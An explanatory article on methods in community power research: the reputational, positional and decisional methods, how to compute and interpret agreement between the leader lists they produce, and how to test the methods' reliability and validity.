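# Multi-method and large-sample studies of community power

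## Three ways of finding out who runs a city

Community power studies, a field within sociology and political science, try to establish through fieldwork who shapes the main decisions of a town or city. Researchers had described American towns in detail before the Second World War, including Robert and Helen Lynd in their books on Muncie, Indiana, but according to the encyclopedia article *Community Power Studies*, those works dealt with power only incidentally. Floyd Hunter, a social worker turned sociologist, made power the whole subject of his 1953 book on Atlanta. A large literature followed, and a 1972 bibliography has abstracts of more than 300 articles.

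Most of that work relies on one of three methods. The reputational method identifies powerful people by asking knowledgeable people whom they consider influential. The positional method lists who holds the top posts in major organizations. The decisional method reconstructs particular decisions and records who made proposals, who blocked them and who won. Domhoff, in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, reduces the methods to three questions: who stands out, who sits, and who wins. Each method produces a list of people and their ties to one another, to organizations and to issues, which makes the results comparable.

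### Asking who is influential: Hunter in Atlanta

Hunter later likened his method to arriving among an unknown people and asking them to take you to their leaders. Rice (1982), in *Who Rules in Local Communities*, distinguishes a one-step version of the method, in which informants name the leaders, from the two-step version Hunter used, in which a panel of judges chooses from a list the researcher has compiled.

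According to Domhoff's *Atlanta*, Hunter began with lists of business leaders from the Chamber of Commerce, government officials from the League of Women Voters and civic leaders from the Community Council. He added "society" names from reporters and others, which brought the total to 175 people. Fourteen judges, mostly upper-middle-class professionals who knew the city well, picked the top ten leaders from the lists, and Hunter kept the 40 people with the most votes. He managed to interview 27 of them. He asked each one who the most important leaders were, how well they knew the others on the list, and which two issues mattered most in the city at the time.

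The researcher therefore counts nominations. The interviews also let Hunter check the judges. Only five people from outside the list drew four or more nominations, and he added them. Domhoff takes this as evidence that the list did not constrain the answers. It is some evidence, but anyone looking at forty printed names will find them easier to mention than a name that isn't there.

The results depend a good deal on which question is asked and who answers it. Most of the 27 named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the city's most important leader. But 21 of them said the chairman of the power company would be the best man to head a new policy committee, because the Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs and left most local matters to subordinates and lawyers. On the question about issues, 23 of 26 leaders mentioned a business association's plan for the growth of the central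 city. Hunter put the same question to 14 planners and welfare workers, who gave housing and slum improvement as many votes as the growth plan. He also asked 34 leaders of the Black community, who thought schools and housing were the main issues. If Hunter had interviewed only the top 40, he would have found one agenda for the city instead of at least two.

Hunter's *Community Power Structure* describes a small, stable top group made up largely of the owners, senior executives and lawyers of the biggest local businesses. They lived near one another, belonged to the same clubs and sat on each other's boards. A new policy usually began in private conversation among a few of them, spread to other business circles and then to closed discussion clubs, and became public only once the outcome looked safe. Officials and civic associations then carried it out. Hunter thought there was more than one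 pyramid of power. *In the Footsteps of Community Power* (1961) describes his picture as a coalition of leaders from several specialized pyramids, or "crowds", with different crowds taking the lead on different issues.

The main criticism of the method is that it measures opinions about power, and people with a reputation for power may not have it. A practical problem, which the political scientist Nelson Polsby pressed, is that the procedure doesn't determine how many leaders there are or where the list should stop, and the judges may not share a standard. Rice reports one repair by the sociologist Charles Bonjean, who asked everyone on the final list to choose and rank its most influential members, so that their answers would determine the cut-off instead of the researcher.

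### Looking up who holds the posts: Mills and the national elite

The positional method identifies leaders by the posts they hold, so it needs no informants. The researcher decides which organizations matter, takes the names of the people in their top posts from printed and archival records, and then collects information on each person's education, career and other posts. The results show which organizations share leaders and which groups are over-represented. For example, if graduates of a few universities make up 1% of the population and hold 30% of the posts, they hold thirty times their proportional share. Such studies can begin with thousands of names, far more than anyone could interview.

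The sociologist C. Wright Mills made the best-known use of the method in *The Power Elite* (1956), a study of the whole United States. Mills looked at the people at the top of the large corporations, the military and the federal government, and traced the social and economic connections among them. He concluded that the three groups overlapped and formed a single "power elite" that dominated the mass of Americans. As Domhoff summarizes the claim, the elite make whatever decisions of national consequence anyone makes, which is much less than controlling history. Mills also considered the evidence from posts and careers only one part of the problem.

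In a city, the same procedure would start with the largest firms and banks, the city government and the main civic bodies. Choosing these organizations is already a judgement about where power lies, because nobody outside them can appear on the list.

The main objection to this method is that a list of posts shows who could affect decisions but cannot show who did, since people may not use the power their posts give them. In *Democracy's Power Structure*, a 1962 review, the sociologist Dennis Wrong illustrates this with two rich men who have the same resources on paper, though one collects paintings and the other collects politicians.

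### Following decisions: Dahl in New Haven

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, objected that neither Hunter nor Mills had examined a series of specific decisions. His study *Who Governs?* (1961) did so for New Haven, Connecticut. Rice, following the political scientist William Schultze, explains that a researcher using this method selects key issues, divides the handling of each into stages, and establishes what people actually did at every stage.

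Dahl chose three "issue areas": party nominations for public office, urban redevelopment and public education. According to Wrong, he used interviews and public records to identify everyone who took part in decisions in those areas between 1955 and 1959. Critics remember his count of successes, meaning proposals that someone either initiated and carried through or vetoed. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, points out that this was only one of six working measures of influence in Dahl's book, and that the other five have received oddly little attention.

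The results depend heavily on which issues are studied. Polsby, who had worked with Dahl, proposed criteria for a key issue: how it affects people, how many kinds of community resources it distributes and in what amounts, and how drastically it changes the existing distribution. These criteria help rule out trivial disputes, but they don't determine how many issues are enough or how long a period they should cover, as the sociologists Michael Aiken and Paul Mott complained.

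Dahl found that only a small minority of residents took part in decisions, and that different sets of leaders were active in each of the three areas. The leaders were of somewhat higher social class than other citizens but did not all come from one stratum. The mayor, Richard Lee, connected the areas. He led a coalition of party politicians, businessmen, civil servants and experts, and could act only within its terms. Dahl called such a system pluralist. He conceded that New Haven was unusual among American cities in its long-standing two-party competition and its vigorous political leadership in the 1950s.

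The main criticism of the decisional method is that the issues chosen for study may leave out those that never reach a decision. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, use "nondecision-making" to mean limiting public decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. They also point out that counting wins can be misleading. If a president sends Congress only bills that most members already favor, they will all pass, but this is little evidence of his power over Congress. The same is true of a mayor who proposes only what the banks will accept.

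### Power, influence and authority

The definition of power that most later writers start from comes from Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, an article of 1957. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl turned this into a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

In his example, a student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor threatens to fail the student unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so the amount of the professor's power, M, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the threat made no difference, M would be zero, whatever the professor's title.

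Dahl says a full description of power also gives its base (the resources A can draw on), its means (what A does with them) and its scope (which of B's actions they affect). A positional list is a list of bases, and Dahl says we can learn about power by comparing bases only so far as we can infer the responses from them. Researchers doing a decisional study observe responses, but only on the issues the study covers. In a reputational study, the informants must combine all of this into one judgement. Dahl doubted that anyone could do so without being arbitrary. He asked who has more power, a professor who can bring ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon or a police department that can stop half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit, and he answered that no valid common scale exists.

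One of his conditions, that A's action must come before B's response, matters directly for fieldwork. Suppose a company president announces policies and everybody complies, but the head of sales proposed each policy first. The president's success then belongs largely to the head of sales. A researcher who reads only the final vote or the public announcement will regularly credit the wrong person, so a decisional study has to trace each decision back to the first proposal.

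Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably in the article, though he granted that other purposes call for distinctions. Bachrach and Baratz wanted to distinguish such terms, and held that A has power over B only when the two are in conflict and B complies for fear of losing something that A can take away. A has influence when A changes B's course without any such threat, open or tacit. A has authority when B complies because the demand seems reasonable in terms of B's own values. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt. The sentry exercises power if the man stops for fear of being shot, but has authority if the man stops because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries.

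Bachrach and Baratz complained that nearly all community studies, including Hunter's and Dahl's, failed to distinguish power from influence. It is hard to see how the methods used could have separated them. A nomination counts the same whether it goes to a banker who can call in loans or to a lawyer whose advice people respect, and the minutes of a meeting seldom record whether the losing side was persuaded or frightened. Bachrach and Baratz thought that close observation of each case could separate the motives, but this is slow work, and most of the literature still does not distinguish the two concepts.

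The terms "centralized" and "decentralized" describe power in a city, not an individual's power. They refer both to how many actors take part in the major decisions and to whether the same actors recur from one issue to the next. A city can be decentralized in one sense but not the other. New Haven was decentralized mainly in the second sense, because few people took part in any one area but the participants changed between areas. Hunter's Atlanta was centralized in both senses, with some rotation in who took the lead. Most cities presumably fall in between, and Rice mentions a proposal by the sociologist Arnold Rose to rank them along a continuum.

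### Beyond the single case

The studies of Atlanta and New Haven reached different conclusions about who held power, but the cities, methods, years and researchers' academic disciplines also differed, so comparing the two studies cannot show why their conclusions differ. The sociologist John Walton, whom Rice quotes, suspected that an investigator's discipline tends to determine the method, and that the method in turn tends to determine the kind of power structure the investigator finds. These two case studies cannot settle whether he was right, because the cities and years differed too.

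Triangulation means applying two or more of the methods to the same city and comparing the results. Because the city is the same, any differences between the lists of leaders must come from the methods or from the different kinds of power they detect, provided that the lists refer to the same period. A single-method study, however careful, cannot show how much of its list another method would reproduce. The political scientist L. Vaughn Blankenship used the reputational and decisional methods in two small communities in New York State and found considerable overlap between the results. Other researchers compared methods in larger cities, including Atlanta and Dallas.

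The other solution is to use the same method in many cities. William Gamson, a sociologist, studied reputations for influence in 54 New England communities, and from 1967 the National Opinion Research Center surveyed 51 American cities, known as the Permanent Community Sample. With enough cities, researchers can examine whether power is more centralized in small places than in large ones, or under one form of government than another. A researcher who studies only one city can only speculate about this, because there are no other cities to compare it with.

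Large-sample studies have less depth because nobody can spend a year in each of fifty cities, and a short instrument repeats its faults everywhere. If the fault is the same in every city, the ranking of cities may still be sound. If it grows with some feature of the city, it can produce a false finding. For example, informants in a big city may know only their own part of it and name different people for that reason alone, which would make big cities look decentralized in the survey. Researchers can distinguish the two situations only by doing fuller fieldwork with several methods in at least a few of the cities.

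## Running several methods in one city and comparing the lists

A researcher who applies two methods in one city gets two lists of names. The agreement rate is the share of names that appear on both. It depends a good deal on choices the researcher makes before comparing the lists, such as where to draw the city's boundaries and how many names each list can include.

### Preparing the lists

*Identification of Minority Community Leadership for Involvement in Transportation Project Planning* (Guseman and Hall, 1977) gives Texas highway planners instructions for finding neighborhood leaders, adapted from earlier research on whole towns. The planner first draws a boundary and counts only posts held inside it, so running the local chapter of a national association counts but sitting on its national board does not. Nominations need the same boundary, because residents asked who has influence,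 with no area specified, may name state or federal politicians. Those politicians cannot appear on a positional list confined to the neighborhood, so the two lists would agree less simply because they covered different areas.

Guseman and Hall would next have planners build each list separately. For the positional list, planners inventory businesses, churches, schools and agencies, and ask a small sample of residents about their memberships and offices over the past five years. Anyone above average in both is considered a leader. For the decisional list, they ask the main participants in several important decisions who else took part, and continue until no new names appear. They also record the phases in which each person was active, from starting the project to carrying it out. For the reputational list, they question the first respondents and then everyone those respondents name. They set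 the cut-off at the average number of nominations among people with at least two.

Ideally a different fieldworker would build each list without seeing the others. Few researchers have had the staff for that, and many have deliberately used one list to start the next.

These cut-offs don't fix the length of a list, so the researcher still has to trim the lists to equal length. This requires ranking the people on each list by nominations, number of posts, or number of decisions influenced. Ties make the trimming awkward, especially for decisional lists. Hoffmann-Lange (2018) reports in *Methods of Elite Identification* that, of the 50 top leaders in Dahl's New Haven study, three had successfully started or vetoed proposals in more than one policy area, 20 had influenced more than one decision within a single area, and 27 had influenced one decision each. To cut that list to 30, a researcher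 would keep the first 23 people and then fill seven places from the 27 who have the same score. Agreement with any other list would depend partly on which seven were chosen. A sensible precaution is to calculate the agreement rate for the most and least favorable choices and report both.

### Calculating agreement

Suppose each list has n names and the two share k of them. There are two common ways to express the agreement:

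simple overlap = k / n

shared names over all names = k / (2n − k)

If two lists of 30 names share 12, the simple overlap is 12/30, or 40%. The lists contain 48 different people, so the shared names as a proportion of all names is 12/48, or 25%. A reader who sees 40% for one city and 25% for another might think the methods agreed better in the first, when the results could be identical. For lists of equal length, a simple overlap of s corresponds to s / (2 − s) on the second measure.

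Some agreement would occur by luck. If both lists were random draws of n names from a pool of N candidates, they would share n²/N names on average. With 30 names per list and 500 candidates, that is about 2, so 12 shared names are far more than luck would plausibly produce. But the size of the pool is a guess, and the result depends on it. If only 100 people in the city were ever serious candidates for either list, the expected number would be 9. If there were only 60, it would be 15, and 12 shared names would be slightly fewer than expected by chance. This is a problem in small towns, where a few dozen people may hold nearly all the posts and attend nearly all the meetings.

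One correction subtracts the expected number, e, from both parts of the fraction:

agreement beyond chance = (k − e) / (n − e)

With 500 candidates this gives 36% for the example, and with 100 candidates it gives 14%.

When two lists differ in length, the shared names make up a larger percentage of the shorter list, sometimes much larger. The number of shared names can't exceed the length of the shorter list, so some disagreement is unavoidable. *An Integrative Analysis of Voluntary Associational Leadership and Reputational Influence* (1965), which compares reputed influentials with formal leaders in four towns, gives the maximum possible overlap next to the actual one. Most other studies leave readers to calculate the maximum themselves.

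### Reputation against decisions in 20 communities

Guseman and Hall collected results from 20 American communities where researchers had used both the reputational and the decisional method. Many of the names are pseudonyms. The last column below is calculated from the two columns before it, where both are available.

| Community | Population | Decisions studied | Reputed leaders who were also decisional leaders | Decisional leaders who were also reputed leaders | Shared names over all names |
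|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | over 100,000 | 3 | 40–58% (per decision) | not available | – |
| Syracuse | over 100,000 | 39 | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| El Paso | over 100,000 | 6 | not available | 71–93% (per decision) | – |
| Petropolis | over 100,000 | 18 | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| Metroville | over 100,000 | 23 | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| East Side | 10,000–24,999 | 1 | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| Farmersville | 10,000–24,999 | 12 | 46% | 54% | 33% |
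| Oiltown | 10,000–24,999 | 15 | 50% | 59% | 37% |
| Cibola | 10,000–24,999 | 2 | 100% | close to 100% | close to 100% |
| Community A | 10,000–24,999 | 25 | 50% | not available | – |
| Community B | 10,000–24,999 | 24 | 67% | not available | – |
| Community C | 10,000–24,999 | 5 | 22% | 69% | 20% |
| Community D | 10,000–24,999 | 5 | 20% | 67% | 18% |
| Community E | 10,000–24,999 | 3 | 56% | 50% | 36% |
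| Bennington | 10,000–24,999 | 3 | 35% | 85% | 33% |
| Oretown | 10,000–24,999 | 8 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Edgewood | 5,000–9,999 | 5 | 43% | 43% | 27% |
| Riverview (New York) | 5,000–9,999 | 5 | 64% | 64% | 47% |
| Oberlin | 5,000–9,999 | 12 | 19% | 75% | 18% |
| Farmdale | under 5,000 | 14 | 94% | 100% | 94% |

In the median community, half of the reputed leaders were also leaders in decisions. The share ranged from 19% in Oberlin to 100% in Cibola, so the median isn't much help in predicting the result for a new city.

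Syracuse is the most informative case because its study covers 39 decisions, more than any other in the table. In *Locating leaders in local communities*, Freeman, Fararo and Bloomberg (1963) worked with Morris Sunshine to compare several ways of finding the city's leaders. Guseman and Hall take their Syracuse figures from a book Linton Freeman published five years later. A third of the reputed leaders were also decisional leaders, and vice versa. About four in five of the people whom either method identified appeared on only one list. Because the two overlap percentages are equal, the lists must be about the same length, so a difference in length doesn't explain the low agreement. A narrow choice of issues is also an unlikely explanation, given the number of decisions studied.

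Robert Presthus studied two small towns in New York State under the pseudonyms Edgewood and Riverview, and followed five decisions in each. His lists also seem to be equal in length. The simple overlap was 43% in Edgewood and 64% in Riverview, although the researcher, the methods, the number of decisions and the approximate size of the town were the same. The towns may have differed, but a few names can also change the rate a lot when the lists are short. If each list had 14 names, the difference between 43% and 64% would be three people.

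Guseman and Hall's own table doesn't support their conclusion that decisional and reputed leaders correspond only in smaller or more isolated communities. Petropolis and Metroville are both large cities with overlaps above 80%, while Oberlin, one of the smallest places, has the lowest figure of all. The same team, Robert Agger, Daniel Goldrich and Bert Swanson, studied both large cities as well as Oretown and Farmdale. In all four communities, they found that every decisional leader was also a reputed leader. Among the other studies, only the one of Cibola reports approximately 100%. The four communities may have been unusually orderly, but the team would also have got this result if it had looked for decision makers mainly among people it already knew by reputation. Without these four, the median share of reputed leaders who were active in decisions drops from 50% to about 45%.

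### Reputation against position

Many researchers expect reputation and position to agree much better with each other than either does with participation in decisions. Guseman and Hall came to this view after reviewing studies in which, they report, the people whom informants considered powerful also held visible positions of authority in the vast majority of cases. They give no percentages for this comparison, so it is hard to say how much better the agreement is.

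Given and Mitchell studied two rural communities in southern Ohio, which they called Riverview (a different town from Presthus's Riverview) and Newtown. Each had fewer than 10,000 people in its center and few jobs outside farming. The researchers asked the county agricultural agent to recommend people who knew the community well. These judges named the people who made things happen or kept them from happening, and the researchers then interviewed most of those with at least two nominations. In Riverview, nine judges nominated 21 or 23 people (the study gives both numbers), and 18 gave interviews. The interviewers showed them no list of names. Six people received four or more mentions as influential in the community generally, and 13 of the 18 respondents named the leading one. Nobody else received more than two mentions, so the cut-off fell in a natural gap, which partly answers Polsby's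 complaint that the method can't determine where a list should stop.

Given and Mitchell then examined whether the reputed influentials had influence in business, civic organizations, schools and local government. In business, all six held at least one senior post in a bank, a local firm or the hospital, and several held two. This doesn't show how many other bank directors had no reputation for influence.

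The comparison for civic organizations has a more serious flaw. The researchers picked six organizations for their commitment to community service but used only three. They dropped the Lions Club and the Kiwanis Club because no reputed influential belonged to either, and the Junior Chamber of Commerce because the reputed influentials were all too old for it. But an organization with no reputed influentials is evidence that reputation and position can diverge, so dropping such organizations makes the two methods look more consistent than they were.

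The strength of the relationship between holding a formal post and having a reputation for influence probably depends on which posts the researcher counts. *An Integrative Analysis of Voluntary Associational Leadership and Reputational Influence* finds that leadership in voluntary organizations does not predict general influence in any simple way, and that these organizations matter much less in some communities than in others. Being president of a bank seems to predict reputation better than chairing a service club.

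The evidence supports the expectation that reputation is closer to position than to participation, but some of that closeness comes from how the fieldwork is done. Researchers often choose informants because they hold prominent posts, and informants find it easier to think of people with titles. Hunter's starting lists in Atlanta also came from organizations.

### How list length changes the rate

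Oberlin has the most striking pair of figures in the table. Only 19% of its reputed leaders were also decisional leaders, yet 75% of its decisional leaders had a reputation for influence. The ratio of these percentages implies that the reputational list was about four times as long as the decisional one. For example, the lists could have had 32 and 8 names, with six in common. Because the decisional list could have covered at most about a quarter of the reputational one, 19% is close to the maximum. The methods could therefore seem contradictory or consistent, depending on which percentage is quoted. Communities C and D have the same pattern. To resolve it, a researcher would trim the longer list to the length of the shorter one and count the shared names again. In the example, the top eight reputed leaders could include anywhere from none to all six of the shared names, depending on where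 those names ranked.

The lists can agree much more at the top than further down. East Side is the pseudonym of a Black neighborhood in a large Texas metropolitan area, where the state planned to widen a freeway. Guseman and Hall took the names of activists from published accounts of the dispute, interviewed 20 of them and 70 other residents, and asked all 90 who was influential. The respondents named 52 people, of whom 43 got only one mention and six got at least three. The top two, the directors of the Model Cities Program and the community center, were both activists in the freeway dispute. Guseman and Hall describe the overlap between top leaders and activists as substantial, which is fair for the top two. For the full lists, the figures in their table are 33% and 20%, one of the lowest pairs in the table.

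One of those two leaders told the interviewers that "no one in this area is really powerful". A reputational survey will produce a ranking even where that is true, because someone always gets the most mentions.

Cut-offs also make cities hard to compare. Given and Mitchell required four mentions in both Ohio communities, but they interviewed 18 people in Riverview and 26 in Newtown. Four mentions came from 22% of respondents in Riverview and 15% in Newtown, so it was easier to qualify as influential in Newtown. In the four towns of the 1965 study, any cut-off based on share of nominations would have produced longer lists in the larger towns. Using lists of equal length is cruder than either rule, but it makes the rates comparable.

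### How the choice of issues changes the rate

Dahl's New Haven figures show how much the choice of issues can change a decisional list. Since 47 of his 50 top leaders had influence in only one policy area, leaving out an area would have removed nearly everyone whose influence was confined to it. A reputational list would have stayed the same, so the rate of agreement between the two lists would have changed without any change in the city or in its leaders' reputations.

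In the 20 communities, the share of reputed leaders who were also decisional leaders was only slightly higher in studies that covered more decisions. The median was 50% among the nine studies that covered 12 or more decisions and 43% among the nine that covered fewer, leaving aside Atlanta and El Paso. Oberlin and Syracuse, both in the group with 12 or more, had some of the lowest shares, while Cibola reached 100% with two decisions. Studying more decisions gives reputed leaders more chances to appear, but it also brings in more participants who have no general reputation, which may cancel out much of the gain.

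The kind of issue studied probably matters more than the number of issues. A freeway through a neighborhood mobilizes the people who would lose their homes, and about a third of the East Side activists were over 65 and faced relocation. Of the 70 residents interviewed, 48 favored the widening, compared with 6 of the 20 people in the leader and activist group, so the list from that dispute is largely a list of opponents. A dispute over school taxes would have brought out different people, and the freeway dispute alone doesn't show how many of them would have been reputed leaders.

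### How dependence between lists changes the rate

The usual formulas assume that each method had a fair chance to produce a different answer, which is rare in practice. According to Hoffmann-Lange, most decisional studies begin with a positional list. The researchers add names from documents and interviews, and remove office-holders who took no direct part in decisions. This finds participants efficiently, but every office-holder is on the list from the start, while anyone who acted without holding a post is added only if the researchers learn of them some other way.

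Starting the second search from the first list can raise the overlap rate substantially. Suppose two independent lists of 30 names would share 12. If starting from the first list puts six of its names on the second list in place of six others, the lists share 18. Simple overlap rises from 40% to 60%, and shared names as a percentage of all distinct names rise from 25% to 43%. A reader could not detect this from the final lists alone.

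The East Side survey has a milder form of the problem, because the 20 activists were among the 90 people who nominated leaders and so could name one another. Agreement was still low, which is more convincing evidence of disagreement than a high rate would have been of agreement.

To limit dependence between methods, a researcher can record how each name first entered the study, then recalculate the rate without the people who came from another method's list. Some of those people would have turned up anyway, so the recalculated rate is a lower bound to report beside the unadjusted one.

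### Comparing reputations with outcomes in Lawrence

All the rates so far compare names, but Schumaker (1991), in *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, made a different comparison in Lawrence, Kansas, where he lived. He studied 29 issues: three about the structure and leadership of local government, six about economic development, four about protecting neighborhoods, four about social liberties, seven about public services and welfare, and five about the downtown. Including routine matters and some that had hardly become issues partly answers Bachrach and Baratz's complaint that decisional studies look only at open controversies.

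Schumaker used interviews and surveys to learn what different kinds of people wanted on each issue, and compared their preferences with the resulting policy. He also ranked the city's notables by reputation for 1983 to 1985. A researcher can compare such a ranking with the outcomes to see whether people with a reputation for power got their way. Most decisional lists can't be used for this, because a person who took part in every dispute and lost them all may still count as an active leader.

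Overall, Schumaker found that elected representatives and ordinary citizens had more influence on outcomes than economic elites, bureaucrats, group leaders or individual activists did. When the community divided along lines such as class, the more advantaged side usually won, though he thought there were arguably legitimate explanations for this. He later acknowledged that readers found these conclusions rather apologetic for a book with "critical" in its title.

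Bachrach and Baratz's warning about counting wins applies here too, since a banker who wants what most of the city commission already wants will look influential. The method works best on issues where reputed leaders and elected officials wanted different things, and there may be only a few of these among the 29 issues. It is still a useful addition to a list comparison because it can identify people who have a reputation for influence and take part but seldom win.

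### Do the methods usually give the same picture?

On his website, Who Rules America, Domhoff writes that the reputational, positional and decisional methods "usually provide about the same picture", though each adds something of its own. His main examples are Atlanta and Dallas. He says later research in Atlanta, including a 1964 book by the political scientist M. Kent Jennings, showed that Hunter was right about the city. For Dallas, he cites Carol Thometz's 1963 study of the city's decision makers, in which he says all three methods led to the same conclusion.

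Rice reads Jennings the opposite way, as finding pluralism where Hunter had found elitism. The overlap figures help explain the disagreement. Jennings followed three decisions, and between 40% and 58% of the reputed leaders were also leaders in each one. At least 58% must therefore have been active in at least one of the three, and the true figure could be a good deal higher. This is fairly strong evidence that reputations in Atlanta had some basis in action, as Domhoff argues. But about half the reputed leaders were missing from any given decision, as a pluralist would expect. The share of decisional leaders who had no general reputation would help most to settle the matter, but Guseman and Hall list it as unavailable.

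The claim about Dallas concerns the conclusions the methods reached. Neither Domhoff nor Rice gives an agreement rate for Thometz's lists, so Dallas provides no evidence on whether the methods identify the same individuals. Pluralists replied at the time that southern cities, and these two in particular, were exceptional.

The evidence from the 20 communities contradicts Domhoff if "the same picture" means the same names. In 11 of the 16 communities where the overlap can be calculated, fewer than half of the people identified by either method were on both lists. Four of the other five are the communities that Agger and his colleagues studied, where the lists may not have been independent. Agreement is still well above chance. With lists of 30 and a pool of 500 candidates, chance would give a simple overlap of 6%, while Syracuse had 33%. The reputational and decisional methods therefore detect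 something in common, but a researcher who used only one of them in Syracuse would have missed two thirds of the leaders the other method found.

Domhoff's claim is easier to defend if it means that the methods identify the same kind of people. Two lists of 30 could share only 12 names but each contain 25 business executives, and both would support the conclusion that business dominates the city. Presthus thought much of the quarrel was of this sort. As Rice quotes him, sociologists found monopoly and called it elitism, while political scientists found oligopoly and gave it the more honorable name of pluralism. To test this version of Domhoff's claim, researchers would need to publish the occupations and affiliations of the people on each list, especially those who appear on only one. If the unshared names on the reputational list are bankers and those on the decisional list are party officials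 and school administrators, the two methods give different accounts of who has power in the city, regardless of how many names the lists share.

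## Deciding whether disagreement is error or a different kind of power

In Syracuse, only a third of the people on the reputational list were also on the decisional list. The mismatch may be error. If power in a city is a single thing and both methods measure it roughly, many names will get onto one list or miss the other by accident. Or the methods may measure different things. Guseman and Hall distinguish the vested authority that goes with an office, the actualized power of people who take part in decisions, and the imputed power of people others believe could get things done. Suppose all the informants name a banker as powerful, but he took no part in any of the 39 decisions. Either they are wrong about him, or he has power that he didn't need to use.

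If the methods disagree because of error, repeating one method with new informants should change the list about as much as switching to another method does. The names that appear on only one list should be a mixed group, and most should disappear when the researcher repeats the method. Conducting more interviews and studying more decisions should make the lists more alike. If the methods detect different kinds of power, each should reproduce its own list, including the names that appear only there, and most of the differences between the lists should remain after extra fieldwork.

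A method can also produce the same error every time. Guseman and Hall quote a warning from Warren TenHouten and his colleagues that randomly chosen residents tend to name people who appear in the media or hold office. In Black neighborhoods, they tend to name middle-aged ministers and officials of service organizations. A second random sample of residents would probably name the same people, however little power those people had, so a stable list does not rule out error.

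### Does a method agree with itself?

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as the agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible. Validity is the agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. In a reputational study, the researcher can split the informants at random into two halves, count each candidate's nominations in each half, and correlate the counts. Half a panel is less reliable than a whole one, so a standard formula estimates the reliability of the full panel from h, the correlation between the halves:

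reliability = 2h / (1 + h)

If the halves correlate at 0.43, the full panel has a reliability of about 0.60.

The evidence on reputational surveys is thin but favorable. William D'Antonio and Eugene Erickson, who repeated the survey in El Paso, thought the technique highly reliable, according to Rice. Guseman and Hall cite a study of ethnic communities within a larger city, in which people in prominent posts and randomly chosen residents named almost the same leaders. Comparing these two groups is a harder test than splitting one panel, because they see different parts of local life. A repeat survey has to come soon after the first, though, because the leaders themselves may change. In Providence, Rhode Island, only three of ten reputed Black leaders were still on the list ten years later, and much of that turnover may have been real.

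Positional lists are easy to reproduce if two researchers use the same criteria, although the criteria may be wrong. Decisional lists are the hardest to test for reliability. Splitting the decisions in two and looking for the same names in both halves would make Dahl's New Haven study look very unreliable, because his leaders specialized in different issues, which he considered a finding about the city. A better test is to have one researcher reconstruct the decisions from interviews and another reconstruct the same decisions from minutes and newspapers.

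### Correcting for unreliability

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. A researcher who knows both reliabilities can estimate what the correlation would have been without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose the number of nominations correlates at 0.36 with the number of decisions influenced across all the candidates in a city, and each measure has a reliability of 0.60. The correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.36 / √(0.60 × 0.60) = 0.60. If both measured the same thing and differed only through random error, the observed correlation would be about 0.60 and the corrected one about 1. Random error therefore explains some of the disagreement between the measures, but not all of it.

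The corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliabilities of the two measures. If both reliabilities were 0.40, it would be 0.90, which would suggest that the measures capture mostly the same kind of power. If both were 0.80, it would be 0.45, which would be more consistent with two different kinds. A researcher who guesses the reliabilities could therefore reach either conclusion.

Researchers often compare only the people who made the leadership lists, all of whom are fairly prominent. Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow sample lowers both reliabilities and correlations, so it is better to keep scores for everyone who was mentioned at all. If the lists are not independent, shared mistakes raise the observed correlation, and the correction then magnifies the increase.

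The formula applies to scores, but many studies publish only lists of names. For those studies, the researcher can compare the overlap between methods with the overlap between lists from two halves of one panel.

### The multitrait-multimethod comparison

Correcting for unreliability removes only random error. To expose systematic error, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one matrix. Most agreement studies use two methods but measure only one trait, general power. Campbell and Fiske thought such a partial matrix was likely to hide how poor the measurement was.

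In a city, the two traits could be influence over schools and influence over downtown redevelopment. Informants would answer a separate question about each, and the researcher would separately score each person's part in school decisions and redevelopment decisions. The figures below are invented, and the reliabilities are in parentheses.

| | Reputation: schools | Reputation: redevelopment | Decisions: schools | Decisions: redevelopment |
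|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation: schools | (0.60) | | | |
| Reputation: redevelopment | 0.50 | (0.60) | | |
| Decisions: schools | 0.36 | 0.15 | (0.60) | |
| Decisions: redevelopment | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.10 | (0.60) |

Campbell and Fiske have four requirements:

- The same trait measured by different methods should correlate well above zero. Here the figure is 0.36 for both traits.
- That figure should be higher than the correlations where neither the trait nor the method matches, which are 0.15 and 0.12.
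- It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. The decisional measure passes, at 0.10, but the reputational measure fails, at 0.50.
- The traits should have the same pattern of correlations under every method, which a researcher can check only with three or more traits.

The correlation of 0.50 rises to 0.83 after correction, so these informants barely distinguish influence over schools from influence over redevelopment. They could be right if the city has general leaders, but then the same people should be active in both areas, and the correlation of 0.10 is evidence that they were not. A defender of the idea of potential power would answer that such people did not need to be active.

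Some of Campbell and Fiske's real examples cast doubt on ratings by acquaintances, which are close to what a reputational survey collects. In a 1934 study, students' ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. After correction for unreliability, the figures are 0.91 and 0.27. In another study, Campbell compared officers' ratings of their own leadership behavior with their subordinates' ratings. Only one of the 11 kinds of behavior met the second requirement, with a correlation of 0.29.

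Social standing would be another useful second trait, because critics complain that reputational surveys confuse status with power. The researcher could ask the same informants whom they most respect, and use wealth and club membership as a separate measure of standing. If the nominations for power match the nominations for respect much better than they match the record of decisions, the survey may be measuring status.

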